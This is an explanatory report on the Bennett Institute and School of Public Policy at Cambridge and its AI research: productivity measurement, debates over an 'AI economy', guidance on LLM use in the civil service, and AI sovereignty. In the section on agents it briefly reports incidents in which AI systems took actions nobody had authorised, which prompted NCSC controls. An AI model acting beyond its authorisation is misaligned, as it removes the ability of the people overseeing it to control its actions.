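# The Bennett Institute for Public Policy at Cambridge and its work on AI

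## What is the Bennett Institute, and who leads it?

The Bennett Institute for Public Policy is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its economists and political scientists study how governments make decisions, why some places prosper while others fall behind, and, increasingly, how artificial intelligence affects both. It opened in April 2018. In August 2025 it became the research core of the Bennett School of Public Policy, a full university department with its own students. Its researchers have written about AI mostly in relation to productivity and growth, the British government's use of AI and reliance on foreign suppliers, and how countries might govern the technology together.

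### From institute to School

The institute is named after Peter Bennett, who read economics at Churchill College, Cambridge, in the 1970s and then built a career in finance. His first gift to public policy at the university was £2.5 million for a professorship, according to the *Report of the General Board on the establishment and re-establishment of certain Professorships* (2016) in the university's official gazette, the Cambridge University Reporter. The institute followed soon after, and press coverage of its launch, such as Times Higher Education's *Cambridge launches policy institute to tackle 'age of disruption'* (2018), mentioned a "major gift". The Reporter's *Notices* (2018) gives the amount as £8 million, payable over five years.

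That £8 million was an endowment. Unlike a research grant, it outlasts any one project, because the university invests the capital and spends the income. Under the rules in Cambridge University Reporter's *Grace submitted to the Regent House on 28 March 2018* (2018), the income goes towards posts (the director, two lectureships and some visiting fellowships) and the general support of the institute. In University of Cambridge's *How 'the business of philanthropy' brought Peter Bennett full circle back to Cambridge*, Bennett called the prospect of an indefinite revenue source "a key attraction" for donors with "an investor mindset".

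The institute's original aims were broad. In *A New Public Policy Institute for the Age of Disruption* (2018), Michael Kenny, the founding director, wrote that a collision between new technologies and contemporary politics was creating new kinds of inequality and anger. He presented the institute as a way to apply Cambridge's scattered expertise to the problem. Times Higher Education listed the digital divide, scarce resources and fairer growth among the issues it would take on. Seven years later, AI had become a leading priority. In *Major new policy school at Cambridge set to advance 'good growth'* (2025), the University of Cambridge announced the new School and named two research priorities: getting AI into use in firms and public bodies, and reviving post-industrial regions.

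Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department of Public Policy* (2024) formally proposed the School. The proposal came with another £10 million, this time from the Peter Bennett Foundation, plus matching investment by the university. Together with the earlier gifts, that makes £20.5 million. The department was established on 1 August 2025, the date of the Bennett School of Public Policy's notice *Bennett Institute for Public Policy expands to become the Bennett School of Public Policy* (2025), and took its first students that October. The School's *Celebrating the launch of the Bennett School of Public Policy* (2025) records a formal launch at the Fitzwilliam Museum on 6 October. According to the university, as reported in BBC News' *New centre to explore how AI can help business*, the department is Cambridge's first major new academic department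 this century.

The rules give the donor no formal say in the research. Three university officers manage the fund: the head of the School of the Humanities and Social Sciences, the chair of the faculty and the head of the department. The university appoints the head of the department for five years, renewable once. A purely advisory board must include at least four outsiders with experience of government, policy and business.

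Two other bodies are easy to confuse with this one. Bennett's foundation also set up the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford, according to the conference programme of the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026). Cambridge is also getting a second policy school, the Rokos School of Government, funded by a £190 million commitment from the hedge fund investor Chris Rokos. UK Fundraising's *Record £190 million gift by hedge fund investor Chris Rokos to Cambridge University* (2026) gave the school's planned start as autumn 2026.

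### Kenny and Coyle

Kenny is now Head of the School. Diane Coyle, formerly co-director of the institute, is Research Director and holds the professorship that Bennett endowed in 2016. The School's page for its *Annual Public Policy Lecture* (2026), updated in December 2026, gives her both titles. Many pages are out of date. The government biography *Professor Dame Diane Coyle DBE* still lists her as co-director of the institute, and The Productivity Institute's *Professor Michael Kenny* still lists him as its director. The School's 2026 conference programme wrongly calls Kenny the Bennett Professor on one page, but gives Coyle that title on others.

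Kenny is a political scientist who studies territory and government, including what Brexit did to relations between the parts of the United Kingdom, how power moves from London to the nations and the English regions, and why people in left-behind towns have lost patience with central government. He argues that parks, high streets and heritage sites deserve public investment as much as the giant infrastructure projects that governments favour. His work bears on AI indirectly, through state capacity, which is a government's ability to decide well and carry out its decisions. This matters for AI because a ministry that can't run an ordinary computer project will also struggle with a chatbot.

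Coyle is an economist who is involved in most of the School's economic writing on AI. She began her career at the Treasury, worked for some years as a journalist, and sat on the Competition Commission, then one of Britain's competition authorities, from 2001 to 2009. According to the Center for Global Development's biography of her, she was later vice-chair of the BBC Trust and a member of the Furman Review, a panel on competition in digital markets. She has written about digital technology since *The Weightless World* in 1997. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Professor Diane Coyle*, the question behind all her work is what it means for an economy to improve and who benefits.

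The School's publications on growth repeatedly use two terms from her field, productivity and the national accounts. Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour worked. Economists use "total factor productivity" for the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. The national accounts are the official statistics from which statisticians calculate GDP. They follow an international standard, the System of National Accounts, last revised in 2025. Coyle's most recent book, *The Measure of Progress* (2025), argues that this framework took shape in the 1940s and now hinders policymakers dealing with a very different economy.

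### Who does the AI work

Much of the practical research concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train on very large amounts of text. Coyle and her colleagues have produced a toolkit to help civil servants work with LLMs. In a separate project, they studied firms in fields from car engineering to special effects that use Epic's video-game engine, Unreal, in their ordinary work. Coyle wanted to understand why organisations find new tools so hard to adopt, even when the tools do in real time what used to take days and an outside contractor.

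John Poquiz, a research associate, works on measurement, and presented a poster at the 2026 conference on measuring the output of hotels. Statisticians estimate a hotel industry's real output by taking what customers spent and removing the change in prices, using an index called a deflator. If hotels get shabbier while their prices hold steady, guests get less for their money, which amounts to a hidden price rise. A deflator that misses this rise makes output look higher than it was. Poquiz used sentiment analysis, which scores how favourable a piece of text is, to build an index of quality from Trustpilot hotel reviews, and then used the index to correct the official British price figures. He found that the conventional figures overstated the growth of real output between 2015 and 2019. A poster abstract is weak evidence for the size of the effect, and people who write reviews are not a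 random sample of guests. But the measurement problem is real, and it is more acute for AI services, because their quality can change a great deal while the subscription price stays the same.

Verity Harding directs the AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO), the School's programme on international AI policy. She advised Britain's Deputy Prime Minister on politics, with a focus on national security, before she became the first global head of public policy at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. There she helped to found the Partnership on AI, a group that brings together companies and civil society organisations. She also wrote *AI Needs You*, a book on how the public can shape the technology. Aleksei Turobov, an assistant professor with a doctorate in political science, leads the project's research. He uses AI tools to sort policy documents by theme, then network analysis to map the coalitions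 and storylines forming among governments. He is interested in the gap between the promises in AI policies and what institutions manage to carry out.

### Money, partners and outside ties

Bennett's endowment pays mainly for posts. It will also pay the full salary of a further Professorship of Public Policy, which the university set up from July 2026, according to Cambridge University Reporter's *Establishment of a Professorship of Public Policy* (2025). Projects need other money. Churchill College's *Building Evidence-Based Policy* names the Economic and Social Research Council (the state funder of social science), the Office for National Statistics, the Productivity Institute, and two American foundations, MacArthur and Rockefeller. The article gives no sums and does not show which funders paid for which projects, including those on AI.

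The Productivity Institute is more a partner than an outside funder. It is a research organisation spread across British universities, with money from UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funding body. Coyle leads its knowledge capital theme and sits on its executive committee, according to The Productivity Institute's page *Professor Dame Diane Coyle*. Kenny works on its governance and institutions theme.

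The closest partner on AI within Cambridge is ai@cam, the university's AI initiative, which Jessica Montgomery directs. It is a separate body that aims to develop AI that serves "science, citizens, and society", and it publishes policy briefs with the School. Its team page also lists Coyle. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, another Cambridge research centre, is also a partner.

Churchill College describes a partnership between the institute and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG on wellbeing and productivity, and the General Board's report lists "corporate partnerships" among the institute's sources of research funding. Churchill College names no AI developer among the funders, though its list is not exhaustive. Several people connected with the institute also have their own business interests. Harding founded and runs Formation Advisory, which advises chief executives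 and public figures on AI strategy. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding* discloses this but names no clients. Coyle founded Enlightenment Economics, a consultancy on technology markets. Antonio Weiss, an affiliated researcher who writes about AI in government, is a senior partner at The PSC, a consultancy that advises public services on AI. Such ties are common in policy research, where people who know how a ministry or a laboratory works have usually worked in or for one.

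### Routes to influence

The School usually publishes policy briefs, short papers for officials that end in recommendations. Getting a minister to act on a brief is much harder than publishing one, and Coyle's outside posts help with this. She is a member of the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, an independent expert committee that advises the government on its plans for growth and monitors their progress. Its members can make recommendations to ministers, according to the council's *Membership*. They are business leaders, academics and trade unionists, and the chair, Clare Barclay, is a senior executive at Microsoft. The council has no statutory powers, so Coyle can use her seat to advise ministers but not to make them act. She also advises the Competition and Markets Authority, the regulator that polices market power.

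The university credits Coyle's work on the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on spending public money, with influencing the Chancellor's decision to overhaul it. But this claim comes from a press release about the university's own staff, and governments rarely change their spending rules because of one economist. The headlines in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *News* include a smaller claim that is easier to check, that the House of Lords cited the institute's work on redefining public-sector productivity. The citation shows that someone read the report, but neither case is evidence that the School has changed British policy on AI.

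Kenny also supports teaching as a slower way to influence policy. He writes on the Bennett School of Public Policy's introductory page that the School's success will ultimately depend on the influence of its graduates. The School took over Cambridge's existing master's course in public policy and added an MPhil in Digital Policy, with a first intake planned for October 2026. Coyle designed and directs the MPhil, which combines economics, political science, computer science and law, and covers subjects from online safety to data governance. It is meant to train officials who can question what technology suppliers tell them. When the university announced the course, Coyle said that the United States and China were "way ahead on AI", and that Britain and the European Union should work on their own comparative advantages. A doctoral programme is due to start in October 2027.

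The School takes no collective position on AI in this work. Posts on its website carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the School's. Coyle's arguments about productivity and Harding's about geopolitics are their own, and their colleagues are free to disagree.

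## What does its research say AI will do for productivity and growth?

Coyle expects AI to greatly change how firms and households work. She doubts that official statistics will show much of this change, or that growth will consist of AI once the change has happened. Her doubt about statistics is much better supported than her doubt about growth.

### What the national accounts miss

GDP adds up what an economy produces, and statisticians value most of it at the price somebody paid. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) starts from the problem that this works badly when nobody pays. In May 2025 ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Just under 4% of users were paying (the paper gives about 3%), and their subscriptions count as household consumption. The other 96% also got something useful, but their use was not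 recorded as consumption. The user numbers are long out of date, but the point does not depend on them. Search engines and social media raised the same problem years ago, and statisticians still haven't agreed on a solution. They could count the cost of running the free service, ask people what they would accept to give it up, or use the price of the paid version.

Firms' use of AI is harder to measure. Much of it comes inside products they were already buying, such as Microsoft 365 or a search engine, and isn't billed separately. Surveys mostly record whether a firm uses AI, not which services it buys or how much it spends. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that around a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but neither shows whether a single employee was trying it or a whole department had been reorganised around it.

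Quality is another problem, the reverse of the one in Poquiz's hotel study, because a service that improves at an unchanged price has really become cheaper. Statisticians' methods cope with cars, whose listed features stay the same for a year or two, but an AI service can improve every few months. Coyle gave an example from telecoms of how much this can matter in an interview, Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum* (2025). She recalled engineers telling the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that its telecoms price index, flat for ten years, was nonsense. She and her colleagues tried several better methods and found that prices had fallen by between 40% and 90%. Correcting the index for this one service added 0.2 percentage points a year to GDP growth. The range of estimates is wide, though, and the right answer depends on a judgement about whether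 to weight services by revenue or by the volume of data.

The deepest problem is that AI changes how people work as well as what they buy and sell. Coyle and Poquiz compare it to steam power. Tables of what each industry bought and sold in the early 19th century would have shown more steam engines going into the cotton industry and more cotton coming out, but they would not have shown the rise of the factory system. Someone had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that. A newspaper might now let AI draft its routine stories and keep a few editors to check them. The editors would be doing a different job under the same occupational code. Any gain ends up in total factor productivity, which is a residual, so a rise in it could come from AI, better management or a mistake in counting the inputs.

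The accounts may sometimes even show a decline when people are no worse off. If a chatbot sorts patients accurately, or settles a legal question that used to take three billable hours, recorded transactions fall. The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this "output-saving technical change". A similar problem arises in public services. Statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide, so a department that does the same job for less money can look as if it is doing less.

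Work can also leave the measured economy. Economists treat an activity as production if you could pay someone else to do it, so filling in your own tax return is production, but GDP excludes it. When AI makes the return easy enough to do at home, the accountant's fee disappears from GDP. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) argue in *AI, household time, and productivity* that there is more scope for this than there used to be. Eight kinds of service that households could provide for themselves, including childcare and food, grew from about 11% of American non-farm jobs in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025. Google's data on its Gemini chatbot also show people using it heavily for education, household management and dealing with banks and government. But the time people spend on most activities shifted by only about five minutes over the two decades to 2024, so an effect of AI on the split between home and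 market is possible but not yet visible.

Coyle and Poquiz would instead collect data mostly on tasks, time and outcomes. Labour surveys would record what people do at work, for how long and with which tools, because job titles won't show the change. Statisticians would track how long it takes to get things done, at work and at home, since many of the big productivity gains in history came from doing something faster. Health and education statistics would cover whether patients recover and pupils learn, as well as the number of appointments and lessons. AI companies already hold much of the relevant data, so Coyle and Poquiz want them to share it with statistical agencies. Coyle told the Technology Policy Institute that this should be part of companies' "social license to operate". Relying on company data may be the only affordable option while agencies' budgets shrink, but the public record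 of AI's benefits would then depend on the firms that gain most from favourable figures.

Her book *The Measure of Progress* extends the complaint beyond AI. Coyle compares GDP to a company's profit and loss account, which no sensible company would rely on alone. She wants a national balance sheet as well, covering infrastructure, natural resources, skills and institutions, so that a government can tell whether the country is growing or just running down its assets. She had hoped the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts would do more about intangible assets, but found the changes "very incremental".

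### Corrado's defence of the existing figures

Carol Corrado, an economist who has long worked on measuring intangible investment, thinks the existing accounts do better than this. In her reply, *Review of "Making AI Count"* (2025), she points out that if AI lets an industry produce the same output at lower cost, the industry's total factor productivity rises. The figure won't show why it rose, but it will reflect the saving, as it did for earlier technologies, and policymakers need that kind of total to judge how much a technology matters.

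She would look for AI in software, because firms get AI capabilities through the software they buy, and developers' spending on software research reflects what they expect AI to do next. Economists studied steam, electricity and computers by adding the gains in the industry that makes a technology to the gains from using it elsewhere. Corrado and three co-authors did the same for software and found that producing and using software and software research accounted for about half of US labour productivity growth outside farming from 2017 to 2024. She concludes that AI has already had a very large effect.

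The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion. Most of the period it covers was before ChatGPT, and the accounts don't separate language models from other software, such as payroll systems. Corrado herself says that the new official category for AI software became "next to useless" almost at once, because developers were putting AI into everything. Half is better read as the most AI could have contributed through software than as an estimate of what it did contribute.

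Corrado agrees with the paper on several points. She accepts that official statistics change far too slowly, and notes that American industry accounts still group software publishers with newspapers and books. She wants better adjustment for quality and more detailed data, and she calls the paper's section on time "a must read". She would also add figures on business functions, such as marketing or research, to the paper's list, to show how firms are reorganising. The two sides disagree mainly about what to fix first, which matters because money is limited. Corrado would strengthen the existing growth accounts. Coyle thinks that treating more intangibles as investment, as Corrado has long proposed, leaves open the main questions of how data creates value and which features of a firm's organisation make it productive.

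### What a firm can sell and what it can't

How well a firm is organised seems to matter a lot for whether it uses AI. In official British survey data, 24.3% of firms with fewer than ten staff had adopted AI by 2025, compared with 44.4% of those with 250 or more. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that good management is associated with adopting AI, and more strongly than with adopting other technologies. Firms that are good at setting targets are more likely to use AI, and so are firms that decentralise product development. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may simply try everything sooner. The stronger link for AI is weak evidence against that explanation, because a general willingness to try new technologies ought to affect all of them equally.

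*The business of business is relationships* (Coyle, 2026), published in October, builds a theory on this difference, dividing a firm's intangible assets into two groups. Knowledge capital is whatever the firm can write down and sell. An earlier version of the scheme, in *Is Generative AI coming for intangibles* (Coyle, 2026), put standard software, data, brands and product designs in this group. Organisational intangibles are relationships with employees, suppliers and customers, and the unwritten knowledge that goes with them. A firm can't sell these without selling itself, and a rival can't easily copy them. Coyle traces the idea to an event in July 2025 where a Dell executive called the company's supply chain its key intangible asset.

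She expects the relationships to be the lasting source of advantage as AI spreads. Generative AI is good at handling recorded information, so once a capability is written down, a model can help reproduce it, and competitors can buy the same model. But a model can't reproduce a firm's relationship with a supplier who moves its orders to the front of the queue because the firm has paid on time for twenty years. Patents and copyright complicate this, since they can keep written knowledge valuable however easy it becomes to copy.

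A bigger difficulty is that AI may move the boundary between unwritten know-how and knowledge a firm can codify. Coyle acknowledges that custom software, predictive analytics and professional services could all become codifiable. She also asks where AI agents fit in the theory, but doesn't answer the question. Some of the economists she cites expect AI to bring knowledge scattered around a firm to head office. Others stress that machine learning systems pick up patterns that no person could put into words, which is close to a definition of tacit knowledge. So the theory looks stronger for trust than for know-how. A system that reads ten years of emails might learn a supplier's habits very well without the supplier trusting the firm that runs it.

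### The argument against an "AI economy"

In December 2026 Coyle applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She was responding to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which the AI developer Anthropic published in September. The paper models the years 2026 to 2030, as AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, output per worker rises and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. Growth is 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. By 2030 AI does 4%, 12% and nearly a third of the economy's tasks in the same three scenarios (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

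At 15.4% a year an economy doubles in about five years. Coyle likens that to China's long boom, which is if anything generous to the scenario, since China averaged nearer 10%. Her case against expecting AI to drive growth by itself goes like this:

1. Economic value comes from meeting people's needs and wants. A capability that nobody wants is worth nothing, however impressive.
2. A transformational technology keeps getting dramatically cheaper. In the mid-19th century an hour of comfortable reading light cost about three hours of labour. By the late 20th century it cost less than half a second.
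3. Once something is that cheap, it takes up little of the economy, even if everything else depends on it. Electricity generation is about 2% of British GDP, and printing is 0.5%.
4. If AI is transformational, it will make many cognitive tasks cheap in the same way, and its share of the economy will fall too.
5. Growth will then have to come from problems that are still unsolved and things that are still scarce. Coyle's guess is human relationships, trust and handmade goods.

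The argument depends mostly on its third step, which doesn't always hold. The result depends on how much more people use when the price falls. In an invented example, people spend 100 units a year, 50 on tasks that AI can do and 50 on everything else, and the price of the AI tasks falls by 90%. If people use three times as much, they now spend 15 on those tasks. Spending on the rest stays at 50, so the AI share drops from half to 23%. If they use twenty times as much, they spend 100, and the share rises to 67%. The share stays at half if they use ten times as much.

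Light and printing ended up on the falling side. Software fits Coyle's argument less well, because Corrado and her co-authors still attribute about half of American productivity growth to software, decades after computers began to get cheaper.

A technology's small share of output is also a poor guide to how much growth it caused while that share was falling. In the example where use triples, AI's share falls to 23%, yet total output doubles at the old prices (from 100 to 200) and grows by only 18% at the new prices (from 55 to 65). Both calculations are legitimate, and the gap between them is the measurement problem again. So Coyle could be right that nobody in 2060 will talk about an AI economy, and Anthropic's extreme scenario, which stops in 2030, could still happen first.

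### What if AI does the rest as well?

In all of Coyle's precedents, including electricity and the printing press, people still had to invent the next solution and do whatever the machine could not. The monks who had copied manuscripts could turn to other work because a printing press only printed. If AI can do the research and much of the remaining work, these precedents are not a guide to its effect on productivity and growth.

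Discovery matters most for growth. Coyle accepts that AI's potential for discovery is "clearly immense", but argues that its effect on growth will depend on how much people value what it discovers. That is true, but it puts no obvious limit on how fast growth could be. If growth depends on solving problems, AI that solves them faster should increase it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* links the extreme scenario to "recursively self-improving AI systems", meaning AI that helps to build better AI, which then does the same.

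Coyle expects spending to move towards what AI can't supply, such as human contact, as it once moved from farming to industry and then to services. But people who lose their jobs to AI may not have the money to pay for it. In the extreme scenario described in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), AI outperforms people at nearly every knowledge task and creates essentially no new jobs to replace the ones it takes. Unemployment reaches nearly 12%, and 18% among cognitive workers. Coyle and Poquiz themselves cite work by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek suggesting that advanced AI could move income from workers to the owners of capital.

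None of this makes 15.4% likely. The scenarios show what follows from assumptions about AI's progress. They come from a company that sells AI, and one of its economists, Peter McCrory, told Axios that they are "not predetermined". Even in the extreme scenario, people do more than two-thirds of the economy's work in 2030, and slow steps like clinical trials and construction could hold back the rest. People also want some things from a person because it is a person, and no improvement in AI removes that. But Coyle doesn't estimate how large that part of the economy could become. Her argument works well if AI remains a tool that people apply to their problems, but it is much weaker if AI does the inventing, a case she spends little time on.

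### The evidence so far

In 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy published a blog post titled *Where are the AI productivity gains?* Most of those gains have yet to appear in British figures. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2026), firms estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, or 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Productivity growth has picked up in information and communication, where firms use a lot of AI, but not beyond its pre-pandemic average. It has also picked up in shops and restaurants, which are much less exposed to AI. Bank staff therefore attribute most of the recent improvement to the business cycle.

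Bank staff attribute just under a fifth of Britain's GDP growth since the start of 2026 to new AI-related activity. Most of this comes from people developing and installing the technology, not from its users becoming more productive. This fits Coyle's suspicion that talk of an AI economy reflects an investment boom.

Surveys of managers have produced similar results. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three. British firms in the Bank of England's survey expect much larger gains, about 0.9 percentage points a year. The academic forecasts collected by Jona-Lasinio (2026), in *Discussion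 of "Is Generative AI coming for intangibles?"*, range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year over the next decade, which is too wide to help in choosing between the two surveys.

Time spent checking AI's output may be one reason the gains are small. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* calls this a "verification tax". Where someone is accountable for the result, an AI's output is a draft, and the real gain is the time saved in producing it minus the time spent checking it. Coyle had raised the same worry in a Bloomberg column excerpted by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), asking whether AI saves time or imposes a "time tax". Answering that for a whole economy requires the time-use data she wants. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, from the newsletter aleximas, is more optimistic about the American numbers. It sees signs of AI gains in a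 large upward revision to the national figures, while granting that this is not the final word.

Revisions to productivity figures can be very large. In September 2026 the ONS announced a new way of counting hours worked, because its main labour survey had been overstating them, partly because people on holiday are less likely to answer. Under the new method, output per hour grew by close to 1% a year between 2009 and 2024, compared with roughly 0.5% in the old figures. That correction is several times larger than the effect the Bank of England attributes to AI, and it supports Coyle's complaint that governments have been relying on poor statistics. But the error had nothing to do with AI or intangibles, and the ONS fixed it by finding better data for a series it already published, which is closer to what Corrado recommends.

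## How does it think the British state should use AI and limit its dependence?

British ministers hope AI will change how government works and save tens of billions of pounds, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* Researchers at the institute have advised them that officials should use language models for work a person can check, and that the government should buy AI in a way that makes Britain less dependent on a few American companies. The advice on language models has held up well in practice. The advice on buying rests on a convincing account of the problem, but its supporters haven't shown what following it would cost.

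### A guide for officials

The most practical result of this work is *Using Large Language Models responsibly in the civil service* (2025), an 80-page guide that Turobov wrote after asking officials in several departments where they needed AI. It is mainly for people who develop policy, analyse evidence or handle administration, and frontline services may need a different approach.

Turobov sorts uses into four levels of risk, from routine tasks to critical decisions, each with its own safeguards. Summarising documents is at the low end, while helping to formulate a policy needs tighter control. He supplies templates for ministerial briefings and research summaries, and advice on wording instructions to a model. Government Transformation's *New guide published to help Civil Servants use AI responsibly* lists the main checks for officials, which are to validate the output, work on approved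 platforms, keep an audit trail and limit access by role.

The guide has separate rules for data, which cover prohibited, restricted and controlled uses. Officials must never put material classified SECRET, or personal data that needs special protection, into a public LLM. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Balancing innovation and accountability* (2025) explains that these models run on infrastructure outside the government's control, so a department can't be sure what happens to a document after sending it. At every level, the model should "inform, not determine" decisions, so the official still makes the decision and is accountable if it goes wrong.

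Turobov's main example is the public consultation. Thousands of people write in about a proposal, and a few officials have days to make sense of the responses before they brief the minister. A model can process the responses in hours instead of weeks. He suggests that departments start with a job like this, because they can easily measure whether it worked. He also wants a Centre of Excellence to collect good practice and keep a register of risks, so that departments don't each learn the same lessons separately.

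### What happened when Whitehall tried it

Government engineers were already working on the consultation problem. Their tool, Consult, sorts responses into themes. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted the more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's review in about two hours for £240, or roughly half a penny each. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If that is their combined time, they spent less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read them all.

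The government also reports that Consult's labels matched those of at least one of two groups of human experts 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match. *Insights*, a collection from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which built Consult, reports that reviewers left the tool's suggested themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. This is a fairer measure, but it may still be too high, since people who start from a machine's suggestion may be inclined to accept it. On the F1 score, which reaches 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and they scored 0.74 against each other. Consult therefore matches an expert about as well as another expert would, which is good enough for a first sort.

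Other evaluations found limits to how much AI tools help. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tried Consult's theme-finding software on a call for evidence with 800 responses. Officials found the main themes sooner but still had to read every response to write the report. In a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, officials found approving the themes mentally demanding. Another tool, Extract, turns planning documents into digital records and cuts the time this takes by about half, but only if someone corrects its drafts. The builders did these evaluations themselves, which is a reason for caution, but their willingness to publish the drawbacks suggests they weren't just promoting their products.

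Using AI to analyse public consultations saves some money, but not much. Doing the work by hand takes about 75,000 working days a year and costs £20 million, so even a perfect tool couldn't save more than that, and ministers are hoping for hundreds of times as much. Most officials use AI only for simpler work, or not at all. The FDA, a civil service union, surveyed more than 2,000 managers and found that nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those users had used it only for basic administrative tasks.

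It is less clear how much officials will keep checking once they trust the tool. DSIT's official record, *Consult*, describes the output as an initial stage, to be followed by in-depth analysis by officials. But DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* says the department planned to use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted the responses. That is sensible for thousands of near-identical campaign letters, but it works badly for the one person who has spotted a flaw in the proposal, because their point will be lost in a count of themes. The water commission's team also read the responses from stakeholders in detail, which protects well-known organisations better than individuals writing alone.

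### From drafts to actions

Turobov's advice works best for models that produce text, which an official can read before anything happens. An AI agent carries out tasks itself using other software and may send an email or change a record before anyone looks, which makes "inform, not determine" much harder to apply. Within six weeks of his guide, the government had added articles on agents to its technical series, *AI Insights* (2025). One of them, *AI Insights: Integrated Agents* (updated March 2026), bars agents that staff set up themselves from making critical decisions unless a human expert is involved. Staff should begin with simple, predictable tasks, test the agent before it touches live data and get a manager's written approval. The department then lists the agent in an inventory and monitors it.

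The National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things that nobody had authorised. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that an organisation should first decide how much freedom an agent needs: to make suggestions only, to act with a person approving each step, or to act alone. More freedom calls for stronger controls, and the organisation shouldn't rely on safety features inside the model. A department now needs to rank the agent's independence as well as the task, which Turobov's levels cover, because a routine job like tidying a mailbox becomes risky when the software can delete emails.

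In November 2026 the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, proposed small "Frontier Teams" inside departments, with permission to redesign services and the processes behind them. In *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need*, Loosemore (2026) agreed with almost all of the proposal but warned the teams against spending the Budget's new £50 million AI fund on scattered chatbots and copilot licences. Loosemore, a veteran of the Government Digital Service, had just used AI to build a website of bin collection days. The site was clear and accessible because the government's shared design system had already solved most of the problems. His argument for such common foundations is close to Turobov's argument for a Centre of Excellence.

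### Advice to ministers before the sovereignty brief

Government engineers also built Redbox, a chatbot that 5,330 officials used at its peak. The government stopped developing it in 2025 because companies such as Microsoft had begun to offer similar tools inside software that departments already used, often under existing deals. The decision was sensible, but it made the state a little more dependent on Microsoft. Coyle and her colleagues at ai@cam worry about the combined effect of many such decisions across departments.

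The institute's case began with ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* (2024), whose foreword Coyle signed with Neil Lawrence, Gina Neff and Jessica Montgomery. The report argued that British policy paid too much attention to the supply of new AI and too little to demand, meaning the problems that people want it to solve. Participants in ai@cam's public discussions in Liverpool and Cambridge hoped AI would cut paperwork and give frontline staff more time with the people they serve. They also wanted someone with the skill and authority to overrule the AI.

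The brief treats Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, as a warning about technology imposed from the centre. The software was faulty and inadequately tested, and sub-postmasters took the blame for its errors, some suffering lasting harm. ai@cam advises designing tools with the staff who will use them, introducing them flexibly and paying for independent technical oversight.

The brief is equally practical about the National Data Library, the government's plan to make important public datasets easier to use. Many of the obstacles are mundane. Officials aren't sure how much sharing the Digital Economy Act 2017 allows, hospitals and surgeries store patient records in different formats, and organisations lack the money to pay people to look after their data. A new platform won't fix any of these by itself. ai@cam recommended starting with trial projects, each tackling one real problem,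 so that the people running them could work through the obstacles and share what they learned. It also called for a review of the gaps between regulators, noting that in 2023 the government gave them £10 million to build up their AI skills and gave the AI Safety Institute £100 million.

### What sovereignty is for

ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) turned the point about demand into an argument about national independence. AI sovereignty, as the brief uses the term, is a country's ability to make its own choices about how AI is developed and used within its borders. Self-sufficiency isn't the aim, and for Britain it isn't possible. The brief gives three reasons to want sovereignty:

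- **Economic competitiveness.** A foreign supplier can withdraw or change a system that British firms rely on, and promising British companies tend to sell up or move abroad if they can't find customers at home.
- **Security.** A supplier can cut off an AI service remotely and at once. Britain was glad to have AstraZeneca when other countries restricted vaccine exports, but a factory on British soil is much harder to switch off than a model in an American data centre.
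- **Democratic governance.** If companies control the systems that deliver public services, elected governments lose some of their power to decide how those services work.

These reasons can conflict. The cheapest system may be the least secure, and the partner with the best model may not be accountable to anyone in Britain. In an April 2025 Project Syndicate column, which the brief cites, Coyle had argued that Europe should start to break its dependence on American technology companies by building its own AI.

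The brief divides the AI supply chain into seven layers and considers which a country most needs to control. The judgements of Britain's position below come largely from a discussion ai@cam held in July 2025 with people from universities, industry, government and civil society.

| Layer | Why it matters | Britain's position |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Influence over where AI goes next | Strong |
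| Data | Systems that fit local language, culture and law | Good rules, underused data |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Access when supply chains fail | Strong in chip design; weak in computing power, chip manufacturing and energy |
| Models | Protection against a foreign owner withdrawing or changing the system | Weak next to the US and China |
| Applications | Control over critical services | Large potential customers, such as the NHS, but weak at adopting new tools |
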